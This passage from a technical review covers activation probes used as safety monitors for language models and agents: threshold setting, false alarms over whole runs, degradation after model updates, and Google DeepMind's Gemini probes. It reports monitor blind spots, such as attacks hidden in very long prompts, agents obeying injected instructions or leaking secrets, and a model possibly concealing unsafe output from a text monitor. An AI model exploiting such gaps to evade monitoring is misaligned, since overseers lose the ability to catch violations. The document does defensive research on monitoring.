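### When to add a probe

A probe used alongside a text monitor is worth training only if it catches violations the monitor misses or saves enough time or money. Measuring their detection rates separately doesn't show whether the two together catch more than the monitor alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe and text monitor detected 43% and 55% of cases, respectively. If the monitor caught every case the probe did, using both would still catch 55%. If their misses were independent, using both would catch 1 − 0.57 × 0.45, or about 74%. Using both could also raise false alarms on up to 2% of harmless conversations, so the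 fair comparison is with a text monitor with a 2% false-positive rate.

To use a probe, the operator also needs access to a suitable model's activations and examples labelled according to its own policy. If the policy changes every week, rewriting a text monitor's prompt is easier than collecting new labels. A probe is more attractive when the policy is stable and the volume is high. It may also help when the text monitor is the same model as the agent. Tillman and Mossing warn that a future model might recognise the monitoring question and conceal its own unsafe output, whereas an ordinary probe involves no such question.

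When a rule can determine whether a call is permitted, the service should simply enforce the rule. For limits that need interpretation, a text monitor can compare the request with the proposed call, but it may be slow. Fayyazi and colleagues' text monitor took about 33 seconds per call, so an agent that makes 21 calls would wait more than 11 minutes. If a probe sent only a tenth of the calls to the text monitor, the wait would be a little over a minute. But the text monitor wouldn't check any violations the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be low enough to miss very few, even if most of the calls it flags are harmless.

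## Alarm thresholds, model updates and production use

To turn a probe's score into an alarm, an operator has to choose a threshold, decide whether a case is a single call or a whole run, and keep the alarm working when the model changes. AUROC doesn't depend on any of these, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm.

### From single calls to whole runs

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless tool calls. An agent that makes 20 harmless calls in a run gives the monitor 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

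1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64.2%

Here p is the false-positive rate per call and n is the number of calls. The chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% for five calls and 40.1% for ten. If every alarm interrupts the developer, nearly two thirds of harmless 20-call runs will be interrupted at least once.

Alarms in the same run are rarely independent, and Gao shows that the false-alarm rate per call is then a poor guide to the rate per run. With a 5% rate per call and 20 calls per run, the share of runs containing a false alarm could be as low as 5%, if the monitor flags either all the calls in a run or none, or as high as 100% (20 × 5%), if it never flags more than one call per run. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms over whole runs.

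Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a linear probe on runs in which one agent asks another for a secret, such as a login token, that the operator has told the second agent never to share. The second agent, based on Qwen3 32B, often refuses for several rounds and then gives in. Before each of this agent's calls, the probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. On new runs, it caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret and flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent never gave in.

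Those harmless runs had a median of 23 calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 69% of the runs would have at least one. The actual share was 59%, because alarms often clustered in the same runs. To get a false alarm in only one harmless run in twenty, Raghav had to raise the threshold so far that the probe caught just 10 of the 38 leaks. That result is somewhat optimistic, since Raghav chose the threshold on the test runs. A threshold chosen on the training runs produced false alarms in 29% of the harmless test runs.

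Like Sarfati's overwrite probe, this one has to be used with a separate record of permissions. When the agent shared the secret just after reading it, the score crossed the threshold in at least 97% of cases, whether the rules allowed or forbade sharing.

### Rare violations

Most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low, because harmless calls outnumber violations. Suppose one call in 1,000 is out of scope, and a monitor catches 90% of these calls and flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are out of scope and the monitor catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless calls. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

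In general, if π is the share of calls that are out of scope, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The same monitor would look excellent on a test set in which half the calls are out of scope, because 99% of its alarms would be right. When only one call in 1,000 is out of scope, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right.

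In Raghav's test, 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. About one call in 48 was a leak because another agent kept asking for the secret. Leaks are probably much rarer in ordinary work, so a smaller share of alarms would probably be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the call to a text monitor, but it is much harder to accept if each alarm stops the agent.

### High AUROC with few detections

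AUROC compares every violation with every harmless case, but a strict threshold depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose 92% of harmless cases score below every violation and the other 8% score above every violation. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases has to lie within that top 8%, where it catches no violations.

Gao found a result much like this in an audit from October 2026. The audit sets each threshold on one group of cases, locks it, and then tests it on another group. It covers four settings:

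- **High-stakes inputs:** whether a bad response to a conversation could do serious harm, the task McKenzie and colleagues studied.
- **Refusals:** whether Llama 3.2 3B is about to refuse a request.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B will carry out an injected instruction that it has just read.
- **Web tasks:** whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

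The first two rows of the table are for monitors that combine activations with a reading of the text, and the other rows are for monitors that use activations alone.

| Setting | AUROC | Detected at the 5% threshold | Detected at the 10% threshold | Actual false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 0.7% and 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 2.4% and 9.1% |
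| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 0% and 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average over the prompt | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% and 0% |
| Web tasks | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold | |

The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. This is partly because the AUROC ranks single attempts, while the threshold applies to whole AgentDojo cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. One high score among the harmless attempts is enough for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher than one for single attempts. The last-token monitor, which Gao had chosen in advance as the main one, caught two cases.

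A monitor that read only the text caught 5 of 14 positive cases at its 5% threshold when each case had one attempt, but only 2 of 38 when each had ten. These counts are small, but they suggest that an operator can't take a threshold from a benchmark with a different number of attempts per case.

The last-token monitor's 10% threshold also flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the cases used to set the threshold had come from the same distribution as the test cases, the probability of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test cases came from different user tasks, and the scores of harmless attempts evidently differed between the two groups.

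Training a probe for the highest AUROC may not produce the best alarm either. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank cases well only where the false-positive rate was at most 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar probe trained for the 5% threshold caught fewer refusals than before, so the method doesn't work reliably.

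### Certifying a threshold

An operator who wants at most 5% of harmless cases to raise an alarm needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The operator doesn't know t, but can collect m harmless cases and use the highest of their scores as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all m cases score below t. Each does so with a probability of 0.95, so if the cases are independent,

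chance that the threshold is too low = 0.95ᵐ

For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. With 58 cases it is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%, so the operator needs at least 59. A 10% limit requires 29 cases, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995.

Additional cases allow a lower threshold, which catches more violations. If the operator uses the r-th highest of the m scores, the threshold is too low when fewer than r of the cases score above t:

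chance that the threshold is too low = Σ C(m, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ᵐ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to r − 1

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. Gao had 100 harmless cases for AgentDojo. A threshold set at the second-highest of their scores has a 3.7% probability of being too low, meaning that it would flag more than 5% of harmless cases. That probability is acceptable, but it rises to 11.8% for the third-highest score, so the 5% threshold was the second-highest score.

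The 59 cases must be independent, so 20 calls from one run don't count as 20 cases. The cases must also come from the same distribution as those the monitor will be used on. For the web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent groups of harmless runs, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

A certified threshold limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any violations, because the highest of 59 harmless scores may be above the scores of most violations. Gao had also required monitors to detect at least 80% of positive cases at both thresholds, and none did.

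Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% threshold by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and by 11 points for refusals. The four settings are case studies, not a random sample of monitors, and the AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, below Gao's minimum of 40. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model. Gao also didn't measure the consequences of false alarms, so we can't tell from the audit whether a monitor with modest detection would still be worth running.

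### After a model update

A probe and its threshold are specific to one version of a model. Operators often change the model, for example by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, or by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and applied the old probes to the new activations. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse.

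Quantisation did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of 840 combinations of probe, layer and update, and never dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning did much more damage, even though Duan used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of combinations after LoRA and in 54% after LoRA on a quantised model. In about 14% of combinations, AUROC ended up below 0.70.

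The damage depended strongly on what the probe detected. Across all types of update, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the personal-information probes but only 8% of the refusal probes. Duan suggests that details such as a phone number occupy small directions that fine-tuning displaces easily. If so, a probe for a narrow permission might be fragile too. But some of the fine-tuning had trained the models to remove personal information, which could also explain the result.

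An alarm's detection rate can fall substantially even when AUROC falls only slightly. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, while the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

The signal was usually still present after fine-tuning. New probes that Duan fitted to the updated activations in 42 combinations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes had failed because the signal had moved to other directions. For example, suppose violations average (2, 0) before an update and (0, 2) after it, while harmless cases stay at (0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates the two groups before the update but gives both a score of 0 afterwards. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them again.

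Duan could often repair a probe without new labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through the old and the new model.
2. Fit a map A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. Apply the old probe to Ah′, where h′ is a new activation.

In the example, A would swap the two entries, so the old weights would work again. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by a lenient standard, which required only recovering half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70. Still, the repaired personal-information probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. An operator with many probes can also predict which ones are likely to have degraded and check those first. Rechecking the 30% of combinations selected using Duan's predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than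 selecting them with simpler methods.

Another approach is to translate several models' activations into a shared form and train a single probe on it. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), probes trained this way averaged an AUROC of 0.966 across four models, compared with 0.963 for probes fitted to each model separately.

Some old probes work on an updated model without any changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have had no further training for chat. Each has a chat version and a distilled version, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples selected with its reasoning model R1. The direction between the average safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on prompts from the same collection.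 Movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its scores, so the direction can rotate without much effect on them.

This agrees with Duan's results better than it first seems to, because the prompts came from XSTest, the same collection used for Duan's refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four kinds. XSTest contains safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. Whether an update damages a probe may therefore depend as much on what the probe is judging as on the training.

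The threshold needs a separate check even when AUROC hasn't dropped. If an update adds 3 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless cases may now cross the old threshold. Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the threshold unchanged, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in another benchmark.

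Inputs or training that target a probe can also make it less reliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines whether a property stays detectable after a model is trained on probe scores.

### Batch size and numerical precision

The activations a probe reads can change even when the model's weights don't. Services usually process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can produce slightly different activations. Changing the numerical precision can also alter them, since fewer bits mean coarser rounding.

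In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much this matters for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The study used 768 probes, batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests, and one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not spam.

For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and 0.08% of individual verdicts changed in a direct comparison of two runs. For probes that read the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by an average of just 0.31 points because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong.

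Most of the changed verdicts occurred where the model had written different text. Rounding can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and all the text after that token may then differ. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size made the two runs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% where it had stayed the same. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

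Khatri recommends using software that gives the same result for every batch size, running the generated text through the model again under fixed settings before probing it, or measuring how often verdicts change. An operator investigating an alarm should also replay the exact tokens the agent wrote. If the agent generates its response again, it may write a different command, for which a different verdict could be correct.

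These tasks were fairly easy, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. The Grounding Probe is sensitive to numerical precision, which is another reason for caution.

### Production probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes in detail how the company prepared probes for a large public service. The probes detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and other data unlike the training set.

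Long prompts caused the worst failures. The researchers hid harmful requests in large amounts of code, with prompts approaching a million tokens in some cases. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks because averaging diluted the high scores. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.

Taking the highest score instead of the average can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to cross the threshold. A long run with many calls carries the same risk. With the highest running average, the method that Cunningham and colleagues used, a linear probe missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts.

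The design that the researchers selected looks at windows of ten tokens. A small neural network first processes each activation and gives the token a value v and a weight a. The score is the highest weighted average in any window:

score = max over t of [Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ], for j from t − 9 to t

The formula shows one of the probe's ten pairs of values and weights. A short attack can fill a whole window, so the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute it. A single odd token has less influence than it would on a plain maximum.

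| Method | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. Its best design performed about as well overall as the selected probe.

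Because attacks are rare, the researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a legitimate security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack, because they considered occasional mistakes on such questions acceptable. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns.

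If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, even a false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean that only about 1.3% of the probe's alarms were right. The researchers therefore sent prompts whose scores fell between two thresholds to a language-model monitor, much as McKenzie and colleagues did, and relied on the probe alone for the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. At a different setting, it did better than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

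Raghav found no such benefit from adding a second detector, but used it differently. The system stopped the agent only if both detectors flagged the call, so the second could cancel the probe's alarms but not catch a leak the probe had missed. The text monitors were also weak at such strict thresholds.

Google DeepMind reports that these findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test datasets, so they don't measure how many attacks the deployed probes catch or how many of their alarms are correct.

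### Lessons for groundedness, conflict and scope

The Gemini probes detect whether a prompt is a request for help with an attack, which is a property of the input. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would detect groundedness, instruction conflict or tool-call scope, each of which needs its own labels. The problem of length also applies to all three, in a different form for each.

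The Grounding Probe averages over the whole answer, so it could miss a single unsupported sentence in a long summary, just as the averaging probe missed attacks in long prompts. Scoring short windows might help, and RAGLens already takes each feature's highest value for a similar reason. An operator would still have to test either method on answers longer than those in the training data.

Two conflicting instructions may be thousands of tokens apart. A window around either one leaves out the other, so a probe can detect the conflict only if the model's later activations combine the two. A useful test would keep the same pair of instructions and gradually increase the distance between them.

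To monitor tool-call scope, an operator could use two thresholds to decide which calls a slower monitor checks against the record of permissions. But the Gemini study covers only prompts, whereas a scope monitor has to score an agent's calls throughout a run. Google DeepMind could also measure missed attacks because experts had collected and labelled examples. If only one call in 1,000 is out of scope, an operator would have to review about 100,000 calls from normal use to find 100 violations. Staging violations, as Fayyazi and colleagues did, is much quicker, but the operator then has to check that the probe also works on violations that arise in normal use.
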